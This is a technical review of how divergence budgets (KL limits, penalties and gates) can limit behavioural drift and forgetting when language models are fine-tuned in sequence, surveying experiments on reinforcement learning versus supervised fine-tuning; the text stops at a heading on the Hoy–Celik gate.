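# Limiting behavioural drift in sequential fine-tuning of language models with divergence budgets

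## Background: sequential fine-tuning, drift and how divergence is measured

Sequential fine-tuning means training one language model on a series of tasks or facts, with each update starting from the weights that the previous update produced. A company might teach a deployed model its new product names in March, a house coding style in April and a change of refund policy in May. Each update has a narrow aim, but all of them alter the same weights, so each also changes what the model does on inputs it was not meant to affect. This side effect is called behavioural drift, and it can make the model better or worse. Forgetting is the part of drift that is a loss, such as lower scores on questions the model used to answer correctly.

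A divergence budget is one way to limit drift. The developer picks a measure of how far the updated model's predictions have moved from those of a reference model, sets a maximum, and shrinks or discards any update that exceeds it. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, applied this method to a model with seven billion parameters. How well a budget limits drift depends on the measure, the inputs used to compute it, and the choice of reference model.

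### Forgetting and its tension with learning

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a toy model with two million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned the next one. The training loss did not include the old tasks, so nothing kept the weights from changing in ways that ruined performance on them. Adding replay, which means further training on earlier material, eliminated the forgetting. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model, sampled examples of the old tasks from it, and mixed those examples into the training data.

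Marek and colleagues define forgetting as any change in a model's outputs on earlier data, which is closer to drift as the term is used here. Keeping outputs on old inputs fixed also keeps scores on them fixed, but outputs can change without scores getting worse, so a budget that limits drift restricts improvements as well as losses. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four models on mathematics and code and compared them with their starting points on 60 combinations of model and alignment measure. After supervised fine-tuning, 28 had improved and 30 had worsened.

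Researchers usually score forgetting over a whole sequence of tasks. Write a(t, i) for the score on task i after training up to task t, with T tasks in all. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, use two averages:

backward transfer = average of a(T, i) − a(i, i), over tasks 1 to T − 1

learning gain = average of a(i, i) − a(i − 1, i), over tasks 2 to T

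A task that scored 90 right after the model learned it and 70 at the end of the sequence contributes −20 to the first average. (Kim and colleagues call the second one forward transfer, a term that elsewhere often means the help earlier tasks give to a task the model has not yet trained on.)

The same formulas give very different results depending on which part of the model is scored. In the classification experiments of Kim and colleagues, the model's own output layer often showed severe forgetting, but a new linear classifier trained on the frozen internal features recovered almost all of the lost performance. Retraining only the output layer closed 96 to 99% of the gap to a model trained on all tasks at once for methods that used replay or distillation, and about three quarters of it for plain sequential fine-tuning. Much apparent forgetting is therefore information that the model retains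 but no longer expresses in its outputs. This still affects users, who see only the outputs, and a budget that compares output probabilities does not distinguish it from loss of the information itself.

A model that never changes keeps what it has learned but cannot learn anything new. This tension between retention and learning is called the stability–plasticity dilemma, and researchers disagree somewhat about how severe it is. Kim and colleagues found that, in the internal features, retention and learning gain moved in opposite directions in all 150 configurations they tried, with a mean correlation of −0.74. When they measured both through the trained output layer, the correlation was weak and its sign varied.

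Marek and colleagues argue that the conflict is not inherent and depends on spare capacity. They pretrained small models on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on text they had generated themselves. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity and could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. The two findings are compatible, since a correlation across existing methods does not prove that every possible method must follow it. The capacity result does mean that the same divergence budget may barely limit how much one model learns but severely limit another.

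### LoRA adapters and merging

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, whose shared inner dimension (the rank) is small, and the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many.

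Merging adds the correction to the weights for good. The next adapter then trains on top of the merged model, and a chain of such merges is a common form of sequential fine-tuning. Until the merge, the adapter is only a candidate update. The developer can throw it away, or merge a fraction of it:

W_new = W + α·BA, with the scale factor α between 0 and 1

Setting α = 0 keeps the old model, and setting α = 1 applies the whole update. (This α is different from the alpha setting in LoRA software.) Halving α halves the change in the weights, but not necessarily the change in behaviour, because neural networks are nonlinear.

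An adapter this small can still do a lot of damage, because low rank restricts the directions in which the weights can move but not how far they go. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. This is a counterexample to the idea that LoRA is safe by construction, but it is limited evidence because they tested one small model and used the same low learning rate for all methods, which may have suited LoRA badly.

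### KL divergence between next-token distributions

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) a probability of coming next. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two such distributions, p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log[ p(x) / q(x) ], summed over all tokens x

The divergence is in nats when computed with the natural logarithm and in bits when computed with base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits. In bits, it is the average number of extra bits per token needed to encode tokens drawn from p with a code designed for q. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

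Suppose only two tokens are possible. The base model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and after an update the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Then:

KL(updated ‖ base) = 0.6·log₂(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·log₂(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.35 + 0.80 = 0.45 bits

KL(base ‖ updated) = 0.9·log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.53 − 0.20 = 0.33 bits

In nats these are about 0.31 and 0.23. The results differ because the first distribution supplies the weights in the average. Putting the updated model first makes the measure sensitive to tokens that the updated model favours and the base model almost never produced, while putting the base model first makes it sensitive to behaviour the update has removed. The gap between the two results widens when the new behaviour was rare in the base model. For example, if an update raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 and one other token has the remaining probability, the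 divergence is 0.53 bits with the updated model first and only 0.14 bits with the base model first.

Hoy and Celik put the updated model first in the divergence, while Marek and colleagues put the base model first. A budget of "0.3 bits" is therefore incomplete without the direction. The update in the first example would pass a limit of 0.4 in one direction and narrowly fail it in the other.

### Bits per token

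Bits per token measures how well one model predicts one text. For a text of T tokens it is

−(1/T) · Σ log₂ p(token t, given the tokens before it)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, their losses are 1, 2, 1 and 0 bits, an average of 1 bit per token. A lower average means the model gave the tokens higher probabilities overall.

The link between total bits and KL divergence depends on who wrote the text. When the reference model generates the text and both models score it, the updated model's expected total exceeds the reference model's by exactly KL(reference ‖ updated) for the whole text. Marek and colleagues use this identity to show that training on self-generated text and penalising KL divergence have the same aim. The identity fails on text written by people, where an update can easily lower the total. If each model scores its own answers,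 the result reflects how confident each one is, and two models can be equally confident in quite different answers.

### From tokens to answers, and from one update to many

Token divergences add up along an answer. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum with one term per token. Taking averages gives the chain rule, which *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) states and proves for language models:

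KL of the whole answer = Σ over positions t of the expected KL of token t, given the tokens before it

The expectation is over partial answers generated by the first model in the divergence. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) notes that the direction of the divergence therefore determines which model must generate the text. Measuring KL(updated ‖ base) for whole answers requires sampling from the updated model. Averaging token divergences over stored text is a valid measure of drift on that text, but it is not the divergence between the two models' answers.

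Total divergence also grows with the length of the response. If the expected divergence stays above some value ε at every position, the total for T tokens is at least εT, as *VeriCache* (2026) notes. Even a small divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 100-token answer.

Divergences of successive updates do not add up in this way, because KL divergence is not a distance. Suppose the update above, from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), is followed by a second that moves the model to (0.3, 0.7). With the newer model first each time, the two steps measure 0.45 and 0.27 bits, which sum to 0.71. The final model's divergence from the original is 1.49 bits, about twice that sum. If the second update had instead undone the first, the steps would have measured 0.45 and 0.33 bits, but the final model's divergence from the original would have been zero.

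For small updates, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the weights. Ten equal steps in the same direction therefore produce about a hundred times the divergence of one step, whereas adding up the divergences of the individual steps gives only ten times. This means a budget that compares each candidate only with its immediate predecessor can admit a long series of small updates that together move the model very far from the original. Comparing each candidate with the original model prevents this, but it also counts every earlier intended change against the next update.

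### What a given divergence rules out

A developer cares less about nats than about behaviour: how often the model refuses a dangerous request, say, or gives the right dose of a drug. Pinsker's inequality connects the two. For any behaviour that one can recognise from the answer, the probability of that behaviour under the two models differs by at most

√(KL / 2), with KL in nats and taken over whole answers

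*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives a short proof that divides all possible answers into those that show the behaviour and those that do not. This grouping cannot increase the divergence. If the behaviour has probability p under one model and q under the other, the divergence between the grouped distributions is at least 2(p − q)². In the two-token example, the true shift is 0.3, and the inequality allows a shift of up to 0.39 or 0.34, depending on the direction in which the divergence is measured.

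With a divergence of 0.02 nats per answer, no probability can change by more than 0.1, so a refusal rate of 95% could not fall below 85%. The limit rises to 0.5 at 0.5 nats and to 1 at 2 nats, where it rules nothing out. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a different limit, √(1 − e^(−KL)), which always stays below 1. This limit is useful in statistics, but at 0.93 for 2 nats and more than 0.99 for 5 nats, it is too loose to be of much use for protecting a refusal rate.

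At a per-token divergence of only 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee for answers of 100 tokens or more. Behaviour need not change, though, because the inequality describes the worst case. A model can accumulate many nats by rewording its answers without changing their content.

A small mean divergence over a set of prompts limits how much the average rate of a behaviour over those prompts can change, but behaviour on a single prompt can still change a lot. For example, a mean of 0.02 nats over 1,000 prompts is consistent with 20 nats on one prompt and zero on the rest. The mean also places no limit on divergence for prompts outside the set.

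### Penalty, constraint and gate

There are several places where a developer can apply a measure of divergence, and the results differ enough that the words should be kept apart. A penalty is a term in the training loss:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ · KL on chosen text

Training then balances improvement on the new task against the divergence it causes. A larger coefficient λ means less drift, but no value of λ corresponds to a known amount of drift. In the experiments of Elcock and colleagues, stronger penalties pulled models back towards their starting behaviour whether the original change had been harmful or beneficial. Strong penalties can also hinder learning. They kept some of the small models that Marek and colleagues trained close to saturation from ever reaching the target loss on the new language.

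A constraint enforced during training instead sets a limit, δ, on the KL divergence. Training improves performance on the new task as far as possible while keeping KL ≤ δ. Divergence is not penalised below the limit, but once the model reaches it, further improvements must not increase the divergence.

A gate measures the candidate update after training has finished, then accepts, rescales or rejects it. It works with any training method and can use measures that training could not optimise directly, such as the share of correct answers on a test. But rescaling can only move the model along the straight line between the old weights and the candidate weights. A constraint applied during training might find an update off that line that teaches the same facts with less drift.

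### Trust regions in reinforcement learning

The idea of limiting an update's divergence came to language models largely from reinforcement learning, where a system (the policy) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The data come from the old policy, so estimates of a new policy's reward are reliable only while the two remain close. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved that the new policy's true reward is at least the estimated reward minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation.

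The theorem supports using a penalty, but its constant is so large that the steps would be tiny, and a smaller coefficient proved hard to choose reliably. TRPO therefore uses a constraint, which limits the average divergence between the previous policy (the first argument) and the new one to 0.01 in the robot simulations. At each step, it computes the direction with the highest estimated gain in reward for a given divergence. It takes the longest step expected to stay within the limit, then shrinks that step until the measured divergence is within the limit and the estimated reward has improved. Schulman and colleagues report that without the shrinking, an occasional large step caused a catastrophic loss of performance. TRPO learned forward hopping and walking, while a comparison method with a fixed penalty coefficient learned neither.

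TRPO's shrinking step is much like a gate that rescales an adapter, but TRPO also accounts for divergence when it chooses the direction of the update, and it repeats the whole procedure with fresh data after every small update.

TRPO is cumbersome for large networks. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced its successor, PPO, which dropped the constraint. The common form of PPO uses clipping, which removes the incentive to push the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each sampled action outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The 2017 experiments also tried a KL penalty whose coefficient doubled or halved after each update to steer towards a target divergence. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping scored 0.82 on a normalised scale, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. Neither clipping nor the adaptive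 penalty enforces a KL threshold, and updates under the adaptive penalty sometimes missed their target by a wide margin. Hoy and Celik cite both TRPO and PPO as methods that restrict updates above a KL threshold, but that description fits only TRPO.

The distinction matters in practice for language models because their vocabularies are very large. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual range, although nearly a fifth of the probability has moved to other tokens. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, although hardly any probability has moved. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) has since proved that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty whose strength varies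 from sample to sample. This result links the two forms of PPO more closely, but a penalty of varying strength still does not set a limit on divergence. Methods newer than PPO restore such a limit. *TROLL* (2025), for example, replaces clipping with KL constraints on individual tokens.

The trust-region theorem protects the reward on the task being trained. It contains no term for abilities acquired earlier, and TRPO measures divergence only in situations that arise in the current task. TRPO also updates its reference policy at every step, so it never limits the total distance from the original model. Whether a small divergence also means little forgetting has to be tested empirically.

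## Does divergence predict forgetting? The 2025 MIT experiments and later tests

A limit on KL divergence protects a model's abilities only if divergence tracks what the model loses. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound how much an update can change the average reward on an old task, given the divergence on that task's inputs. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, the bound guarantees a change of at most 10 percentage points only if the mean divergence is at most 0.0002 nats per token. A developer can check this very strict limit only for old tasks whose inputs are available, and a general-purpose model has far too many abilities to check them all this way.

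Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed measuring divergence on inputs from the new task, which is more convenient because the developer already has those inputs. They found that this divergence predicts forgetting well and called the relation an empirical forgetting law. No theorem connects divergence on a new task, such as answering chemistry questions, with an earlier ability, such as writing Python, so the evidence for the law is experimental.

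### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT investigated why reinforcement learning seemed to damage models less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on given example answers. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or tool use, which requires correct calls to external programs. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. SFT used the same questions. Stronger models wrote the example answers for mathematics (DeepSeek R1) and chemistry (GPT-4o). In a fourth experiment, the researchers trained OpenVLA, a robotics model with seven billion parameters, to pick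 up a can in simulation and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

The MIT researchers measured forgetting on six benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), IFEval (following precise instructions) and HumanEval (programming). With any method, a model forgets less if it is trained less, so comparing single runs would have been unfair. They instead trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, and compared the best retention each method achieved at a given accuracy on the new task.

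Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on old tasks stayed nearly constant. SFT reached similar accuracy, but only by degrading old abilities. The loss was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp drop in old scores. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry SFT on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off.

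### The forgetting law

Finding out what drives the difference takes hundreds of runs, which would require too much compute with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small three-layer network sees a handwritten digit and must name a digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, any even digit counts as correct. Like a question to a language model, the task has many perfect solutions. They pretrained the network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured forgetting by its accuracy on clothing.

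One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another chose labels at random, from 0 and 4 for even digits and from 1 and 5 for odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit with the correct parity. Each method had about 500 runs, counting checkpoints saved partway through training.

When the researchers plotted forgetting against the average KL(base ‖ updated) on the digit pictures, the runs from all methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two SFT labellings had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting but followed the same curve.

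The same fit for the language models gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates because the errors average to zero. This is weak evidence, since the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average to zero. Some of the scatter may well be noise, but some may arise because divergence on the new task does not capture all of the forgetting.

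### The oracle test

Divergence could correlate with forgetting without causing it. A higher learning rate moves a model further from its starting point and also damages more of its old abilities, so divergence and forgetting would rise together in any large sweep. The oracle test partly addresses this concern because it changes the training labels.

Suppose the pretrained network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.16 and each of the five odd digits 0.04. The closest distribution that is always correct drops the odd digits and rescales the even ones to 0.2 each. Its divergence from the base distribution, with the new distribution first, is log(0.2/0.16), or about 0.22 nats. Always answering "0" is just as correct, but its divergence is log(1/0.16), or 1.83 nats. (The paper writes the objective with the base model first. That divergence is infinite for any distribution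 that rules out wrong digits entirely, but leaving out the infinite terms gives the same solution.)

Shenfeld and colleagues computed this closest distribution for every picture, drew labels from it and trained on them with ordinary SFT. The network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning and had the best trade-off of any method they tried. The loss function and architecture were the same as in the SFT runs that forgot most, and only the labels differed. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not protect old abilities through something special in its algorithm. They also used SFT to train a network on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning, and it matched that network on both tasks.

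This is the best evidence for the law, but the toy setup makes the test easy. In pretraining, the network had seen digits with labels drawn at random from those of the correct parity. The oracle labels nearly reproduce that data, so training on them is close to continuing the pretraining and teaches the network little. Nobody can run the same test exactly on a language model, because that would require summing over every correct answer to a question.

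### Rival predictors

Other explanations of forgetting start from how far the weights or the internal activations move. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to each candidate on ParityMNIST:

| Measure of change | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL, updated model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
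| Weights, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Weights, L2 norm weighted by importance for the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, L1 norm | 0.52 |
| Activations, L2 norm | 0.55 |

Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting and small ones sometimes caused a lot, which is evidence against any rule that only caps the size of an update. It is much harder to tell which direction of KL divergence better predicts forgetting, and this matters because Hoy and Celik's gate uses the direction that puts the updated model first.

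Shenfeld and colleagues also examined the popular idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. In their runs, the updates were sparse because the 16-bit number format used for training rounded away very small changes. When they switched to 32 bits, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. The rank of the update did not explain the difference in forgetting either, since every method produced full-rank changes.

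They then looked at single training steps and found that steps causing more divergence on the digits also tended to point more in the direction that raises the loss on clothing. They acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain this, and the question remains open.

### Tests on other language models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but in their experiments forgetting tracked KL divergence less closely. They trained models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with SFT on answers from a much larger model and with SFT on correct answers that the original model had generated. Each cell below gives KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), followed by the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

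| Trained on | Model | SFT, own answers | SFT, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Llama 3.2 1B | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| IFEval | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 1B | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| MMLU | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Countdown | Llama 3.2 1B | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
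| Countdown | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Across all 18 results, the correlation between divergence and forgetting is 0.52. Much of the weakness comes from mixing tasks. Within each training task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. The scale of KL differs greatly between tasks, presumably because Chen and colleagues summed it over whole answers and Countdown answers are long. A divergence of 70.6 on Countdown went with no forgetting, while a divergence of 3.0 on MMLU went with a loss of 14 points. Any single budget strict enough to reject that MMLU update would also reject the harmless Countdown update.

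Even within a task, KL mainly distinguishes GRPO from SFT. Between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger divergence forgot *less* in four of the six rows. This weakens the case for a KL gate, which will usually have to choose among candidate updates from the same kind of training.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law in a setting closer to everyday updating, where a model must absorb new documents. One collection contained 5,000 invented news passages that change facts about people and organisations. The other, BioASQ, contained biomedical texts. For each model and collection they had six fine-tuned versions, made with different methods, and they correlated KL per token on the training data with forgetting:

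| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

With only six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, and none of these does. Padmanabhan and colleagues themselves warn about the sample size. Too little forgetting could plausibly explain the lack of a significant correlation for Llama's instruction following, which ordinary fine-tuning on BioASQ left unchanged, but not for Qwen's mathematics score, which fell from 49.9 to 35.1. The results do not refute the law, but they provide no support for using it to rank a handful of similar updates.

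Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) give a more direct counterexample in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They used the same Qwen model and the same kind of science questions as the MIT group, but measured KL on benchmarks for old abilities. The model trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from the original than the SFT model, yet it had kept more of its old skills. This is a single pair of models, and the reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model instead of the original. Still, a gate that computed KL on retention questions would have picked the SFT model, which had forgotten more.

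Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that preserving internal circuits matters more than preserving outputs. After reinforcement learning, the model still used about 68% of the attention heads in the original circuit, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. But they located that circuit with chemistry questions, so the overlap is only indirect evidence about programming or common-sense abilities.

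Some researchers already treat the law as settled. *GFT* (2026), which proposes a new training method, uses average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting. SFT had both the largest KL and the largest losses in its experiments, but comparing SFT with methods that stay close to the original model is again an easy test of the law.

### Where low divergence comes from

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in at least two ways that could keep a model close to its starting point. It is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers sampled from the current model, and it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry task. They compared two on-policy methods, GRPO and a simpler one that learns only from correct samples, with two methods that train on fixed data, SFT and SimPO, the latter of which learns from pairs of right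 and wrong answers. Both on-policy methods kept more old abilities and reached the same accuracy with less divergence. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

The mathematical reason is the same rescaling as in the oracle test. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability s. Sampling from it and keeping only the correct answers produces the always-correct distribution closest to the model. The divergence between the two, with the new distribution first, is −log s, or 0.51 nats for s = 0.6. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to the closest perfect policy if the set of policies the model can represent has a suitable geometry. Neural networks generally lack this geometry, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that a real model will reach that policy.

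The formula also sets a minimum divergence for learning. If a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability 0.001, any update that makes it always correct on that question must produce a divergence of at least 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits. This minimum also applies to on-policy training, which would need around a thousand samples to find one correct answer. A budget measured on the new task therefore partly limits how much the model can learn, and the limit is tightest for facts the model knows least about. In simulations with simple probability distributions, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also begins to cause forgetting when the target is far from the model's starting distribution.

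#### Closest labels are not enough

Chen and colleagues' SFT on a model's own correct answers is the closest test in a real language model to the oracle test. Its labels come from the rescaled distribution that the theory recommends. Yet the table above shows that Llama lost 34.6 points after training on MMLU this way and diverged far from the starting model. Training for two epochs on a limited set of samples evidently moved the model well past the distribution that produced them. When the researchers generated fresh answers at the start of each epoch, forgetting was mild or absent at comparable accuracy. This fits the idea that the final model's divergence matters, and it is a good reason to measure a candidate update's divergence after training instead of relying on the training method to keep it small.

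Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, studied how SFT can lose old behaviour altogether. They model the outputs as a mixture, with a share β for old behaviour and 1 − β for new. If the two never overlap and the training data contain only new behaviour, the SFT objective is

log[1 / (1 − β)] + a term for how well the model fits the new behaviour

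The first term is smallest at β = 0, so training pushes the old share towards zero even when the model represents the old behaviour perfectly. The paper's version of reinforcement learning keeps the old share and disturbs the old behaviour by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the old and new behaviours move further apart.

The comparison favours reinforcement learning by construction, because reinforcement learning's target distribution includes the old behaviour and the SFT target does not. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show this by adding old examples to the SFT data. The share of old behaviour the model retains then equals the share of old examples in the data. The mixture also leaves out prompts, but in a language model a refusal and a chemistry answer respond to different questions and need not compete for the same probability.

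The mixture shows how much the direction of a divergence budget can matter. If a model has an old share of 0.75 and an update erases that share completely, the divergence is log 4, or 1.39 nats, with the updated model first, but infinite with the base model first.

#### Two challenges to the on-policy explanation

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested an on-policy method called SDPO, in which a copy of the model that has seen extra information, such as a solution, corrects every token of the model's own answer. They trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. The most stable version of SDPO learned mathematics faster than GRPO, improving from 32.7% to 56.4% while GRPO reached 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. Another version fell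 to nearly zero on everything after the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

So sampling from the current model is not enough. Wang and colleagues prove that SDPO's target diverges from the original model at least as much as the closest target with the same success rate, and usually more. They conclude that SDPO must forget more, but this assumes the forgetting law and does not test it. The drift they measured directly was in the weights and in embeddings of the answers.

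Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that on-policy sampling is not necessary either. They reran earlier comparisons with gentler SFT. On a tool-use task with Qwen 2.5 7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced accuracy on the new task by 1.03 points and reduced forgetting on old tasks by 9.27 points. They also found SFT settings that matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting for Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU, which was Chen and colleagues' worst case for SFT. With the same adjustment, a model learned science and then tool use without losing the science.

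Chen and colleagues had reported the opposite, that low learning rates reduced forgetting but never reached the target accuracy. The results probably differ because learning rate and batch size interact, and the groups did not search equally widely. The MIT sweep for language models did not go below a learning rate of 0.00001, so it may also have missed some of the gentler settings. These findings are consistent with the forgetting law, since smaller steps plausibly leave a model closer to its starting point, and any method could then achieve low divergence, at least on tasks like these. But they weaken the original evidence, because much of the correlation in language models depends on a difference between SFT and reinforcement learning that careful tuning can remove.

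### Prediction and control

A gate can use divergence to reject updates or to shrink them. Rejecting updates works only if KL predicts which candidates will do harm. Shrinking them also requires that lowering a particular update's KL preserves abilities the update would otherwise have destroyed. Correlations across training runs, however strong, can support only the first use.

Experiments with KL penalties come closer to testing whether limiting divergence reduces forgetting, and their results are mixed. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that, in LoRA training of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, a penalty coefficient of 0.01 nearly eliminated forgetting but slowed learning somewhat. A coefficient of 0.001 still reduced forgetting substantially, and the models learned slightly more than without a penalty. Combining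 the penalty with replay of general training data worked best.

Padmanabhan and colleagues used a stronger penalty coefficient, 0.1, with full fine-tuning on documents. For Qwen 2.5 3B on the news passages, the penalty raised the mathematics score from 23.9 to 36.2, close to the original 37.2, but reduced the gain in news knowledge from 18 points to 11. For Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the instruction-following score from 68.1 to 64.9. The worst result was for Qwen 2.5 3B on BioASQ, where the penalised model learned nothing measurable about biomedicine and still lost more instruction following than the unpenalised one.

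There is less evidence on shrinking an update after training. Wang and colleagues took a model that SDPO had trained on mathematics and merged the update at half strength. The model's score on graduate-level science questions recovered from 58.7 to 62.3, close to the original 62.9, and its logic score rose from 74.5 to 76.4, still well below the original 81.6. They chose the scale in advance and did not tie it to a KL limit. Their results also suggest why a limit on average divergence may protect some abilities better than others. The largest losses were on benchmarks moderately different from the training data, while scores on very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. Divergence on the new task does not show which old abilities fall in that middle range.

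The problem is worse for single facts, because forgetting depends on how close the model already is to answering incorrectly. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.52 to the right answer and 0.48 to a wrong one. An update that swaps these probabilities makes the model answer incorrectly, at a divergence of only 0.003 nats. For another fact, the probability of the right answer can fall from 0.99 to 0.60, at a divergence of 0.46 nats, about 140 times as much, and the model still answers correctly.

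Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tracked this kind of margin for individual facts during LoRA training. They made small changes to the weights and built a model of how each margin responds. Its predictions for new small changes correlated with the actual margin changes at 0.974 to 0.998, far higher than any correlation between KL and forgetting in a language model. But all five of their preregistered predictions about forgetting, which were based on this model, failed. In the smallest language model they tested, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any for which they had checked the margin predictions.

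Upper bounds on the probability that a given fact is lost were more successful. A simplified bound, which assumes that each fact's response to a nudge stays constant during training, failed in 14 of 112 test conditions. The complete bound allows for changes in that response and held in all 112. However, it gives assurance only for facts whose margin is large compared with those changes, and it requires plain gradient descent. With Adam, the type of optimiser most fine-tuning uses, the responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps.

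From many training settings, Joshi and colleagues choose the one with the largest gain on the new task among those that keep the average accuracy loss on old tasks below a set tolerance. This rule doesn't use divergence. The tolerance is a budget in accuracy points, which a gate could apply to a finished update as easily as a KL limit. It covers only abilities that someone has thought to test, but they found that a small subset of the old tasks was enough to choose good settings.

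## The Hoy–Celik gate: measuring, rescaling and rejecting an update

The gate that Hoy and Celik published in October 2025 lets the developer set a budget in accuracy points, bits per token or KL divergence. After each round of fine-tuning, the gate tests the candidate update on questions about earlier material, then merges all of it, merges a fraction of it or discards it. The candidates come from SEAL, a system in which a language model writes its own training data.

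### SEAL and its forgetting problem

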